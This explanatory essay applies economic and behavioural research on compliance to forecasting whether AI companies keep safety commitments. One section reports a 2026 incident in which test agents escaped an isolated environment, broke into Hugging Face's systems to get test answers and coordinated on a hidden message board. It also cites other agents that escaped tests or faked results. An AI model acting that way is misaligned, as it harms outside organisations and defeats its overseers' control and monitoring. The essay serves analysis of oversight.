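# Predicting whether AI developers and users will comply with safety commitments and oversight

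## Who has to comply, with what, and what counts as compliance

Compliance with AI safety commitments is the extent to which companies that build advanced AI systems, their staff and their users do what safety promises, policies and laws require. A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to take or avoid some action for safety reasons, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or withholding it until better protections exist. These promises matter because there is still little binding law on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most industry risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

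Voluntary compliance means following a rule or keeping a promise when no authority compels it. It depends on what the people deciding stand to gain, what they fear, what they think is right, and what they expect others to do. Researchers have studied such decisions for decades, in laboratory games and in the field, but mostly outside AI and often with individuals as subjects. Anyone who wants to use that work to forecast how an AI company will behave first has to establish who must comply, what exactly they must comply with, and what would count as compliance.

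### Developers, staff and users

Developers are the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2023, the White House secured commitments from leading AI companies, including a promise to have both insiders and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they could do. The testing was to cover risks including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to control other systems by itself.

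A company makes the promise, but its staff have to carry it out, often under time pressure and with incomplete information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an unusually specific rule. When an automated monitor sends its most severe alert about a model's behaviour, responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing a large experiment for a false alarm wastes expensive computing time, but letting it run may allow something dangerous to continue. The value of the company's promise to monitor its models therefore depends on whether its engineers are willing to pause the activity.

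Users come in two kinds. Individuals who open an account accept the developer's terms, which commonly forbid, for instance, using the model to break into someone else's computer. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system made by someone else in their own work or services, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its help page. California law requires businesses to disclose that they are using a chatbot, including in customer service, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*

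The three groups also differ in who oversees them. Oversight means checks by someone who can detect and correct a breach. Managers and security teams oversee staff, and developers oversee users, largely through automated filters. Regulators and journalists oversee the developers, as do any outside evaluators the developers let in.

### What stands behind an obligation

Many of the best-known obligations are voluntary public promises. Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The eight commitments include red-teaming, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and research on society's greatest challenges. There is no penalty for breaking them, and nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them.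 The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are also voluntary, as is the accord on outside auditors that the heads of several large developers signed at the White House in September 2026.

A second type of obligation starts with a safety framework, a developer's own written policy on which risks it will test for and what it will do if they appear. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to follow their frameworks and is enforced by the state, although the developers decide most of what the frameworks contain. In *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), the law firm Jenner & Block called SB 53 the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced models.

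Legislatures have written other duties into law, such as the chatbot disclosure rule. A company can lobby against a statute or argue about its meaning, but it cannot change the text whenever it likes, as it can with its own policy.

These types overlap in practice, because general law can apply to voluntary promises. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues, in part, that OpenAI's public statements about the safety of its testing misled people. It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation. No court had ruled on the claims when International Business Times UK reported the filing in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the state's argument succeeds,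 even a voluntary promise will carry some legal risk in California.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a developer promises that if a model scores above a set threshold on a test of hacking ability, the company will stop training it until outside experts have approved the security around it. The promise can end in four ways.

- **Kept.** A model passes the threshold, training stops, and it resumes only after the experts have looked properly and approved.
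- **Kept in letter only.** The company stops the training run and carries on with a near-copy of the model, or it gives the test in so weak a form that no model ever reaches the threshold. Nobody can point to a sentence that the company violated, yet the protection that the sentence described does not exist.
- **Rewritten before it binds.** A few weeks before a model is likely to pass, the company raises the threshold, or replaces the pause with a duty to write a report. It is never in breach of the policy in force on the day.
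- **Broken.** A model passes and training goes on, with the promise still standing.

People who argue about whether AI companies keep their word often fail to distinguish breaking a commitment from rewriting it. When a company rewrites its policy, a reviewer who checks conduct against the current version will record compliance, while a critic who remembers the original wording will record a betrayal. Rewriting should be its own category because it can be entirely proper. A company may learn that its test was badly designed, and a policy that could never change would soon be useless. A rewrite is suspicious when it comes just as the old text was about to constrain the company.

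The 2023 commitments show how much a commitment's wording can leave out. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release its strongest model yet without having any obligations under that text. In September, the White House changed the comparison for the enlarged group of signatories to each company's own most advanced model. This version covers such a release but still excludes any model weaker than the company's best.

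The four outcomes do not distinguish deliberate breaches from unintended ones. Wang and colleagues point out that well-intentioned companies may struggle with measures that need coordinated action, since a voluntary scheme is less likely to move markets or reorganise supply chains. A company can also break a promise because it overestimated its own engineering, or because a message never reached the right person. Forecasters have to allow for these unintended breaches, which call for different evidence from deliberate ones, because a company's sincerity is only weak evidence that its warning systems work.

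### Published evidence, compliance and safety

Outsiders seldom see compliance directly and have to judge it mostly from what companies publish. Wang and colleagues, for example, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found documentation good enough to show that the company had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the documentation was too weak or there was none.

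So a company that scores zero on a commitment may still be keeping it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, asked companies to publish anything about their practices, and companies have sound reasons not to describe in detail how they secure their model weights. That may partly explain the very low average score on weight security, 17%. Scores can also overstate compliance. The researchers used only what companies disclosed about themselves, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company could score well by describing a practice that it applied inconsistently. They defend this choice as fair because it leaves companies in control of their own scores. For a forecaster, that control is a drawback, because the scores measure disclosure and actual compliance could be higher or lower.

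Predicting compliance is a narrower task than predicting harm. A developer can run every test it promised and still release a dangerous model, because the tests may not detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Containment has a similar weakness. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, under current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction) will stay inside their test environments. Conversely, many breaches harm no one, as when a company publishes a promised report a month late.

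### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 bears on nearly every part of this subject. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into computer systems, and it had left off the safeguards that restrain its public products to find the upper limit of the models' abilities. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the setting as a "highly isolated environment", and it later added that the models had no direct internet access. The models still got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test answers.

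*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried it out. By OpenAI's own account, its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, about a week after the main break-in, and its investigators connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day. California's lawyers give a different account, writing that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In both accounts, Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did.

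According to OpenAI's August account, one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, weeks before the breach, and had also seen agent activity on an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already used monitors on many of its training runs to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

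The main source on what OpenAI promised is the California Attorney General's Office, which is suing the company. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it conducted such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

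He is partly right about the other labs. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models reached the open internet from test environments it had meant to seal off, then entered outside organisations' real systems, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California says that OpenAI alone has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts use different definitions, and OpenAI's figure comes from its own reports rather than confirmed attacks. Still, the comparison suggests that companies know of more incidents than the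 public list includes.

Even the outside inquiry was narrow. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates include the attack on Hugging Face but not the sightings in May or most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

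Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on the promise in question. If it promised to isolate its tests, it did build and check an isolated environment, but the environment failed, which looks more like a failure of safety than of good faith. If it promised constant oversight in the terms California alleges, that promise is much harder to reconcile with monitors that were not running. Staff who saw trouble in May seem to have lacked clear rules on when to escalate a concern and who could stop a test; OpenAI says it is now supplying such rules. A forecaster would have needed different information to anticipate each of the failed environment, the inactive monitors and the warning that led to no action.

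An outsider in the spring of 2026 could not have read OpenAI's internal alerts, but could have learned something about what the company and its staff stood to gain or lose, how precisely they had worded their assurances, who was checking on them and what their rivals were doing. Which of these facts let an outsider predict whether a promise will be kept, kept in letter only, rewritten or broken?

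## How self-interest and concern for others enter the decision to comply

The standard economic model of compliance starts from self-interest alone. Gary Becker applied it to crime in 1968, and Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied it to income tax in 1972. In its simplest form, someone who is considering a breach compares what the breach would save with what it would cost on average. Suppose that complying costs an amount c, that someone able to act on a breach would notice it with probability p, and that the offender would then lose an amount F. A breach saves c for certain and costs pF on average, so a purely self-interested person complies only if

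c ≤ pF

For a developer that has promised outside testing before each release, the cost of complying, c, includes the testers' fees, the staff time and the revenue lost while the release waits. The White House commitments carry no penalty of their own, so the expected penalty for breaking them, pF, comes only from the chance of public embarrassment or of a lawsuit under general law. On this model, companies would break any of those commitments for which c is greater than pF.

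Tax authorities have long known that the model, taken at face value, underestimates compliance. It implies that few people will pay where audits are rare or penalties small, but modern tax systems have few audits and modest penalties, and most people still pay. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) lists three explanations from earlier research. Companies and banks report people's incomes to the authorities, so the chance of catching an evader is much higher than the audit rate. Taxpayers may also overestimate the chance of an audit. Finally, people may pay out of duty, guilt or respect for a social norm.

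Only the last explanation requires a motive other than self-interest, since the other two correct the value of p, the probability of detection. A forecaster studying an AI company should make the same corrections before attributing compliance to conscience. Leaks and outside victims can make detection more likely than formal inspection alone would, as when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The forecaster should also use the value of p that the company's decision-makers believe, whether or not it is accurate.

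### Adding the other motives

A fuller version of the condition adds three terms:

c ≤ pF + r + a + s(q)

The symbols stand for the following, with every term except p and q in money:

- c is the cost of complying, including profit and time lost.
- p is the detection probability, the chance that someone who can act on a breach notices it.
- F is everything the decision-maker loses if that happens, such as fines, damages and lost contracts.
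- r is the commercial or reputational gain from complying, such as customers who will pay more for a product with a good safety record.
- a is the weight the decision-maker puts on harm to others and on honesty, measured as the most they would give up to avoid causing the harm or telling the lie.
- q is the share of others whom the decision-maker believes to be complying, and s(q) is the pull which that belief exerts.

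A forecaster has to avoid counting the same loss twice. If customers would leave a company only after a scandal, the lost business belongs in F, but if they choose the company because it publishes good test results, their business belongs in r. Because q is a belief, it can also be wrong. Yuval Feldman, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, points out in *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* (2025) that appeals to what others do work poorly when people underestimate how many others obey. The work is a chapter of his book on whether governments can trust the public to comply voluntarily.

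The term a is deliberately broad. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) uses "social preferences" for any motive that leads people to help others more than someone maximising their own material payoff would. These motives include altruism and fairness, but also ethical commitments that have little to do with anyone else's payoff, such as following a norm because of the kind of person one wants to be. An engineer who refuses to sign a false test report may be thinking of the public or of her own integrity, and both motives count towards a.

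Adding the terms assumes that changing the penalty leaves the other motives as they were, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call separability. They review fifty experiments and find that this assumption often fails, because a penalty can weaken or strengthen *a*. The sum therefore describes decisions under fixed rules reasonably well, but is less reliable for predicting what happens when the rules change.

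The inequality also covers only two options, full compliance and open breach. A developer that can rewrite its promise has a third option, which may save most of c with little risk of a penalty, so the forecaster has to make a separate comparison for it. The inequality does not cover accidents, such as the failure of OpenAI's test environment.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has promised to hold back a new model until outside testers finish their work, which will take three more weeks. Waiting would cost $10 million. The company's leaders estimate that an early release has a 20% chance of being exposed, and that exposure would cost them $20 million. The expected penalty, pF, is therefore $4 million, well below the cost of waiting, so the self-interested model predicts a breach.

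Now suppose that keeping the promise would bring in $3 million of business from cautious customers (r), and that the leaders would give up $2 million to avoid breaking their word and putting the public at risk (a). They also believe that half of their competitors keep similar promises, and this influences them by $4 million times that share, or $2 million. The right-hand side is now 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = $11 million, which exceeds the $10 million cost. The forecast therefore changes to compliance, even though each added term is smaller than pF.

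The margin is only $1 million. The table shows how much each quantity would have to change on its own to reduce the margin to zero.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Forecast becomes a breach if it is | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying, c | $10 million | above $11 million | up 10% |
| Detection probability, p | 20% | below 15% | down 25% |
| Loss if exposed, F | $20 million | below $15 million | down 25% |
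| Gain from complying, r | $3 million | below $2 million | down 33% |
| Weight on harm and honesty, a | $2 million | below $1 million | down 50% |
| Believed share complying, q | 50% | below 25% | down 50% |

When the decision to comply is close, the forecast is more sensitive to a given percentage change in c, which is what the developer or user gives up by complying, than to the same percentage change in any other term. This is because c is alone on one side of the comparison, while several terms share the other. A forecaster who wants to know whether a promise will be kept should therefore first ask how much the developer or user will soon have to give up to keep it.

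An analyst might estimate the cost of a three-week delay reasonably well from a company's revenue, but have almost no idea whether a is zero or $5 million. Most of the doubt about the forecast then comes from a, even though a given percentage error in a matters less than the same percentage error in the cost of the delay. The terms can also change together. If a rival breaks the same promise and releases early, waiting may now cost $12 million, and the leaders may revise q down to 25%. Even though nobody's conscience has changed, the right-hand side falls to $10 million and the company breaks its promise.

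The other motives have little effect when keeping a promise is very expensive. If the delay in the example cost $100 million and everything else stayed the same, doubling *a* would not change the decision. Unless *a* grows with the stakes, concern for others changes the decision only when it is already fairly close.

### Cooperation that depends on other people

The evidence for s(q) comes mainly from public goods games, in which players can keep money or put it into a common project. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, ran an influential version with 44 students at the University of Zurich. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens. Every token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. A selfish player would therefore contribute nothing, whatever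 the others did. Each player ended with 20 tokens if everyone contributed nothing, and 32 if everyone contributed everything.

Each student then filled in a table showing how much he or she would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll selected one player in each group whose table would determine that player's real contribution, so careless answers could cost money. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build up a reputation.

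Of the 44 participants, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 wrote zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. In the inequality, s(q) rises with q for about half of these people. The 13 who always gave nothing had no motive strong enough to outweigh losing 0.6 tokens on each token given.

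Even the conditional cooperators were biased in their own favour. Only 11.9% of the entries in their tables were higher than the contribution they were responding to, and only four of them matched the others' contributions exactly. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this bias, together with the free riders, explains why cooperation usually declines when people play such games repeatedly.

The pattern in this small sample of 44 students has held up in later studies. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications, with more than 7,000 individual observations in total, and found that conditional cooperators were the most common type, free riders were frequent, and very few people contributed a substantial amount regardless of what others did. When Herrmann and Thöni repeated the experiment in Russia, the share of conditional cooperators was close to what Fischbacher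 and colleagues had found in Switzerland, though the mix of other types differed.

Economists disagree about how much of this apparent cooperation is real. When people play the same game against computers, so that no other person can benefit, about half still appear to be conditional cooperators, which suggests that some players misunderstand the game. But in games whose payoffs let researchers tell confusion from cooperation, most players who match others one for one seem to understand the game. For forecasting, the rarity of unconditional contributors matters more than the exact share of conditional ones. If AI developers resembled these players, few would keep making a large sacrifice for a shared benefit while they believed their rivals were not.

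### Honesty when nobody can check

Many safety commitments are promises to report something truthfully, such as a test result. To study honesty, researchers commonly ask people to roll a die in private and report the number, and pay them more for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, so p, the chance of detection, is zero. Researchers can still compare a group's reports with what honest rolls would produce.

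*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond 2016, 2019 version) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. If everyone had followed their financial interest, they would all have reported the best-paid outcome, but on average people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, they took home an average of 62 cents. These group averages cannot show how many people lied or by how much.

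The average report hardly changed with the size of the reward, even though the most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. People also did not become less honest when they repeated the task. Behaviour was very similar in nearly a dozen studies where the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter, which suggests that a dislike of lying accounts for more of people's restraint than concern for a victim does.

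If *a* were a fixed sum, lying should become more common as the gain from it grows. The rate of lying stayed flat for gains up to $50, which could mean that *a* grows with the gain, or that the gains offered were far from the amount at which most people in these experiments would start to lie. These explanations give very different forecasts for an executive who could gain millions from a misleading test report, and we can't tell which is right from experiments that stop at $50.

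Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people tell the truth. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the better-paid outcome. When the researchers raised the true share of better-paid outcomes from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. This is probably because a liar attracts less suspicion when many honest people report the better-paid outcome. A purely internal aversion to lying cannot explain the increase, since the lie was the same. In another test, people lied less when the experimenters could see the true draw, even though the procedure protected them from any material consequences. The researchers conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

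The wish to be honest fits neatly into a, but the wish to be seen as honest behaves more like r, because it depends on what an audience can work out. A company whose staff care about looking honest will be more careful with claims that outsiders can check than with claims that would sound equally plausible whether true or false.

One result bears directly on s(q). The researchers shifted participants' beliefs about how many others would report the better-paid outcome by more than 20 percentage points, and the participants' own reports did not change significantly. Because expectations about others matter much more for contributions to a common project, a forecaster might expect a rival's misconduct to weaken compliance with a promise to fund shared safety research more than compliance with a promise to report test results accurately. This inference comes from two kinds of laboratory game,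 and nobody has tested it on AI companies.

### A tax that nobody enforced

A small church tax in Bavaria may be the closest field equivalent to a voluntary commitment. Members of the Protestant church owe a local tax of between €5 and €100 a year, depending on income, and the church asks them to work out the amount and transfer it themselves. The church could legally check payments against income tax records, which would expose every underpayment, but it had never done so before the experiment. Other people do not learn who has paid. Because there is no enforcement and little reputation at stake, pF and r are both close to zero, and a member pays only if c is no greater than a + s(q).

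Dwenger and colleagues linked church payments to income tax records, so they knew what each person owed and paid. About 20% paid at least the full amount. Of those who underpaid, 92% paid nothing, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*. The trial covered 35,603 taxpayers. Fewer than 9% of eligible members in these parishes attended services, so most of the taxpayers were not devout churchgoers.

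Some of the 20% might have paid because they wrongly feared an audit. To test this, the researchers told a random group of members that there would be no audits, and compliance barely changed. They also found a cluster of people who paid exactly what they owed. Someone motivated by generosity or guilt would have no particular reason to stop at the legal amount, so the researchers take the cluster as evidence of a sense of duty to obey the law.

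In the trial, one in five people paid with no external reason to do so, which the self-interested model cannot explain. The other four in five withheld at most €100 a year, so most people's internal motive to comply was weak even when complying was cheap.

This result is much less encouraging than those of the die-rolling studies, perhaps because inflating a die roll requires a false statement, while a church member can avoid paying by ignoring a letter. If that explains the difference, companies should be more likely to comply with a rule that makes a named executive certify that a test took place than with one they can break by staying silent. But the studies also differed in amounts, countries and participants, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation.

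Some members received a shorter letter with the deadline and the tax rates on the front page. J-PAL reports that payments rose by 43.4% among people who had previously underpaid. Part of what looked like selfishness may have been confusion or inconvenience, but the new letter also made the legal duty to pay more prominent, so its simplicity may not explain the whole increase.

### Feldman's doubts about motives as predictors

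Feldman accepts that people have such motives but doubts that intrinsic motivation, the wish to comply for its own sake, can reliably predict who will comply, partly because researchers disagree about what the term means. Psychologists traditionally reserve it for activities that people find rewarding in themselves. Legal scholars include morality, fairness and respect for legitimate authority, though these motives don't make a task such as filling in a tax return enjoyable. Guilt is also hard to classify, because a person who complies to avoid it is responding to something inside herself but is also avoiding a kind of punishment.

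Measurement is harder still because people often comply for several reasons at once, and an observer cannot easily tell which was decisive. In an earlier article, *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations* (2011), Feldman gives the example of someone who obeys the law because she believes that others do. She may care about her reputation, which is an external reason, or she may identify with the group, which is closer to an internal one. Similarly, if an AI company publishes a safety report just before a large sale to a cautious government, an observer cannot tell from the report alone whether a high r or a high a explains its conduct. Feldman handles this by defining voluntary compliance as compliance without state coercion, regardless of motive, because an outsider can observe whether the state used coercion.

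His other objection is that morality appears important in laboratory studies, but field experiments have found no advantage for it. He cites a randomised trial by Barak Ariel in which letters containing moral arguments did not significantly improve tax reporting. Dwenger and colleagues also found generally weak responses to letters that appealed to morality or described what others paid.

These trials weaken the case for moral appeals more than the case for moral motives. If a letter fails to change behaviour, we learn that it did not raise a, but not how large a already was. In the church tax trial, moral appeals did little, but a fifth of members were already paying without enforcement. Ariel's trial also supports Feldman less than it first appears to, because letters threatening penalties did not significantly improve reporting either. Feldman also describes a large online field experiment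 in which moral framing was the most effective way to get people to do an unpleasant task they had already committed to. A company deciding whether to keep its own promise is more like those people than like a taxpayer who receives a letter from the tax office.

Some measurement is possible. Feldman and colleagues developed a questionnaire on how readily people accept excuses for breaking rules, and the answers predicted whether people intended to commit minor offences, after allowing for their fear of punishment and their view of social norms. But people don't always act on their intentions, and few executives would answer such a questionnaire candidly for a forecaster. So, as Feldman argues, an outsider has no dependable way to measure a directly for a particular company's leaders, and has to infer it from what they did when honesty or caution went against their interests.

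### Predicting shares of a population

A forecaster can sometimes predict how many organisations will comply without knowing each one's motives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 organisations use the same AI model under the same rules, that complying would cost each of them $10,000, and that all the terms except a add up to $9,000. Each organisation complies if its a is at least $1,000. If the forecaster knows that 60 of them meet that condition, he or she can predict that 60 will comply without knowing which ones. If the cost rises by $1,000, those with an a below $2,000 stop complying.

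In their *Supplemental Material*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2015) put the same idea into a formal model of the church tax. They rank people by the strength of their intrinsic motivation and derive two cutoffs. People below the lower cutoff evade, people between the two pay exactly what they owe, and people above the upper one donate extra. A person at the lower cutoff values paying one more euro 1 − p(1 + θ) times as much as keeping it, where p is the chance of an audit and θ is the penalty for each euro evaded. With no audits this ratio is 1, so only people who value paying a euro at least as much as keeping it will pay in full. If p were 0.5 and θ were 0.2, the ratio would fall to 0.4, and people with much weaker intrinsic motivation would also pay in full.

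This answers part of Feldman's objection, but the forecaster still has to find out how motives are distributed in each setting, because the distribution in one may not hold in another. Averages can also hide differences in how people react. Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016) found that telling people about a legal norm weakened the motivation of those who had little to begin with and had no effect on those who had a lot.

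Predicting what share of people will comply is more useful for some rules than for others. Feldman advises policymakers to ask what proportion of a population has to cooperate. The public gets most of the benefit of a chatbot disclosure rule if 80% of businesses tell their customers they are talking to a chatbot, but if the same share of users obey a ban on using a model to attack hospitals, the remaining 20% could still do enormous damage.

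The method works better for users and deployers, who are numerous, than for developers. If one of the seven original White House signatories changed course, the share that complied would move by 14 percentage points. For a group that small, a forecaster can use the share as a starting probability for each company, then adjust it for what is known about the company's costs, exposure to detection and past conduct. The forecaster can do this even before settling whether firms behave like the individuals in these studies.

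## When penalties and rewards help and when they backfire

A new penalty can change the other motives in the compliance inequality, sometimes for the worse. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes recount that in December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The number of firefighters calling in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year the firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432.

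Economists use the term "crowding out" when a penalty or reward weakens a sense of duty or concern for others that was already part of why people complied. "Crowding in" is the opposite, when a penalty or reward strengthens that motive.

### Adding crowding to the inequality

Suppose that a, the weight a decision-maker puts on harm and honesty, depends on the penalty F, and write it as a(F). Raising the penalty by one dollar then changes the right-hand side of the inequality by

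p + a′(F)

where a′(F) is the change in a for each extra dollar of penalty. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. If the detection probability p is 20%, an extra $1 million of penalty adds $200,000 of expected loss. If the same increase lowers a by $300,000, the decision-maker has $100,000 less reason to comply than before. A penalty backfires whenever a′(F) is below −p, so crowding out does the most damage where offenders are seldom caught.

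Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish categorical harm, which comes from the mere presence of an incentive, from marginal harm, which grows with the incentive's size. Categorical harm can make compliance less likely under a small fine than under no fine. In an invented example, a developer's leaders would give up $2 million to avoid breaking their word, but only $1.2 million once any fine leads them to see the matter as a business decision. To make up for the lost $0.8 million, the fine has to exceed $4 million if the probability of detection is 20%, or $16 million if it is 5%.

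Their own model describes someone who contributes to a public project and receives a new subsidy of size s. For each unit of subsidy, the benefit from contributing changes by

1 + λ₀(λc/s + λm)

The 1 is the effect of the subsidy on a purely self-interested person. λ₀ is the strength of the person's motives before the subsidy, and λc and λm are the subsidy's categorical and marginal effects on those motives. Because λ₀ multiplies both effects, crowding out can be greatest among people with the strongest motives, and three experiments that measured people's motives separately did find more of it among them.

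An incentive can increase cooperation while crowding out people's other motives to cooperate. Irlenbusch and Ruchala ran a public goods game with 192 German students, some of whom could win a bonus for being the highest contributor. Without a bonus, the students contributed 37 units on average, 12 more than purely selfish players would have. A high bonus raised the average to 53, but this was only 3 more than selfish players would have contributed for the same bonus. From these results, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the bonus had 26% less effect per unit than it would have had if motives had stayed constant.

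Cardenas found crowding in when Colombian villagers who depended on a shared natural resource played a game about using one. Without a fine, they took 44% less than purely self-interested players would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than purely self-interested players would have under the same fine. A much higher fine had almost no further effect, so Cardenas concluded that the villagers treated the fine as a reminder that their choices affected everyone.

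### Why the same fine can weaken or strengthen a motive

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes identify four ways incentives crowd out motives. The most common is framing, which fits 49% of the fifty experiments. People take the incentive as a cue that self-interest is appropriate and stop asking what is right. In 29% of the experiments, people may have learned something unwelcome about whoever set the incentive. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, German students could send money to a partner, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Senders who threatened a fine for returning too little got less back. Only a third of the senders who could threaten a fine chose not to, and they earned 50% more than those who did.

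A dislike of being controlled may explain 25% of the experiments. Children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but after receiving toys for helping, they helped 40% less often. The remaining mechanism, which may explain 18%, works more slowly. When incentives are widespread, onlookers attribute good conduct to the incentives, conclude that few people are public-spirited, and gradually adopt the values they take to be normal. In the inequality, this lowers q, the share of others the decision-maker believes are complying. These percentages overlap because some experiments fit several explanations.

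Crowding in appeared in 31% of the experiments. One design that produced it was a public goods game in which players could spend their own money to fine free riders, so the punishment came from people with a visible stake in the common project. The survey cannot show how common either effect is outside the laboratory. Nearly all the games involved sharing or cooperation, where players had generous motives that incentives could weaken, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that the results have little bearing on ordinary shopping or paid cleaning work. A company that tests its models only because customers insist on it has no generous motive for a fine to weaken.

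The effect of a penalty also seems to depend on who receives the money. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who then failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Requiring them to compensate the partner did not change average performance, because more selfish people worked harder and more public-spirited people worked less. When the compensation went to the experimenter instead, participants could no longer see it as buying their way out of the task, and the public-spirited group complied more.

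*Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) found that people spent less on preventing accidents when they faced a fine that would go to a good cause than when they faced damages of the same size. Perhaps a fine feels less like a punishment if the money does some good. Fines on AI developers usually go to the state, so they resemble the fines in this study more than the damages.

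A fee can work better than a fine. In *Fee vs Fine* (Teixeira, 2024), players could take money from someone else. A fee paid beforehand reduced the total taken, while an equal fine afterwards had no significant overall effect, partly because some people took more when they faced a penalty. In *Deviant or Wrong?*, Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao found that neither punishment alone nor information about social norms alone made people behave better. They suspect that punishment fails when people doubt its legitimacy, because the doubt gives them an excuse to be selfish.

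### The day-care fine

The best-known case of a penalty backfiring is in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. By comparison, the monthly fee was about $380, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

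The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from their figures for each centre.

| Centres | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation that Gneezy and Rustichini offer for this result requires no change in anyone's conscience, although people often cite the result as proof that fines destroy conscience. The contract did not cover lateness, so at first parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often. The centre might even have expelled their child. Once the centre introduced a small fine, parents had reason to think they would face nothing worse. They tested this over several weeks, found that nothing else happened, and came later still. Removing the fine did not bring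 back their earlier uncertainty. In terms of the inequality, the fine may have lowered parents' estimate of F and left *a* unchanged.

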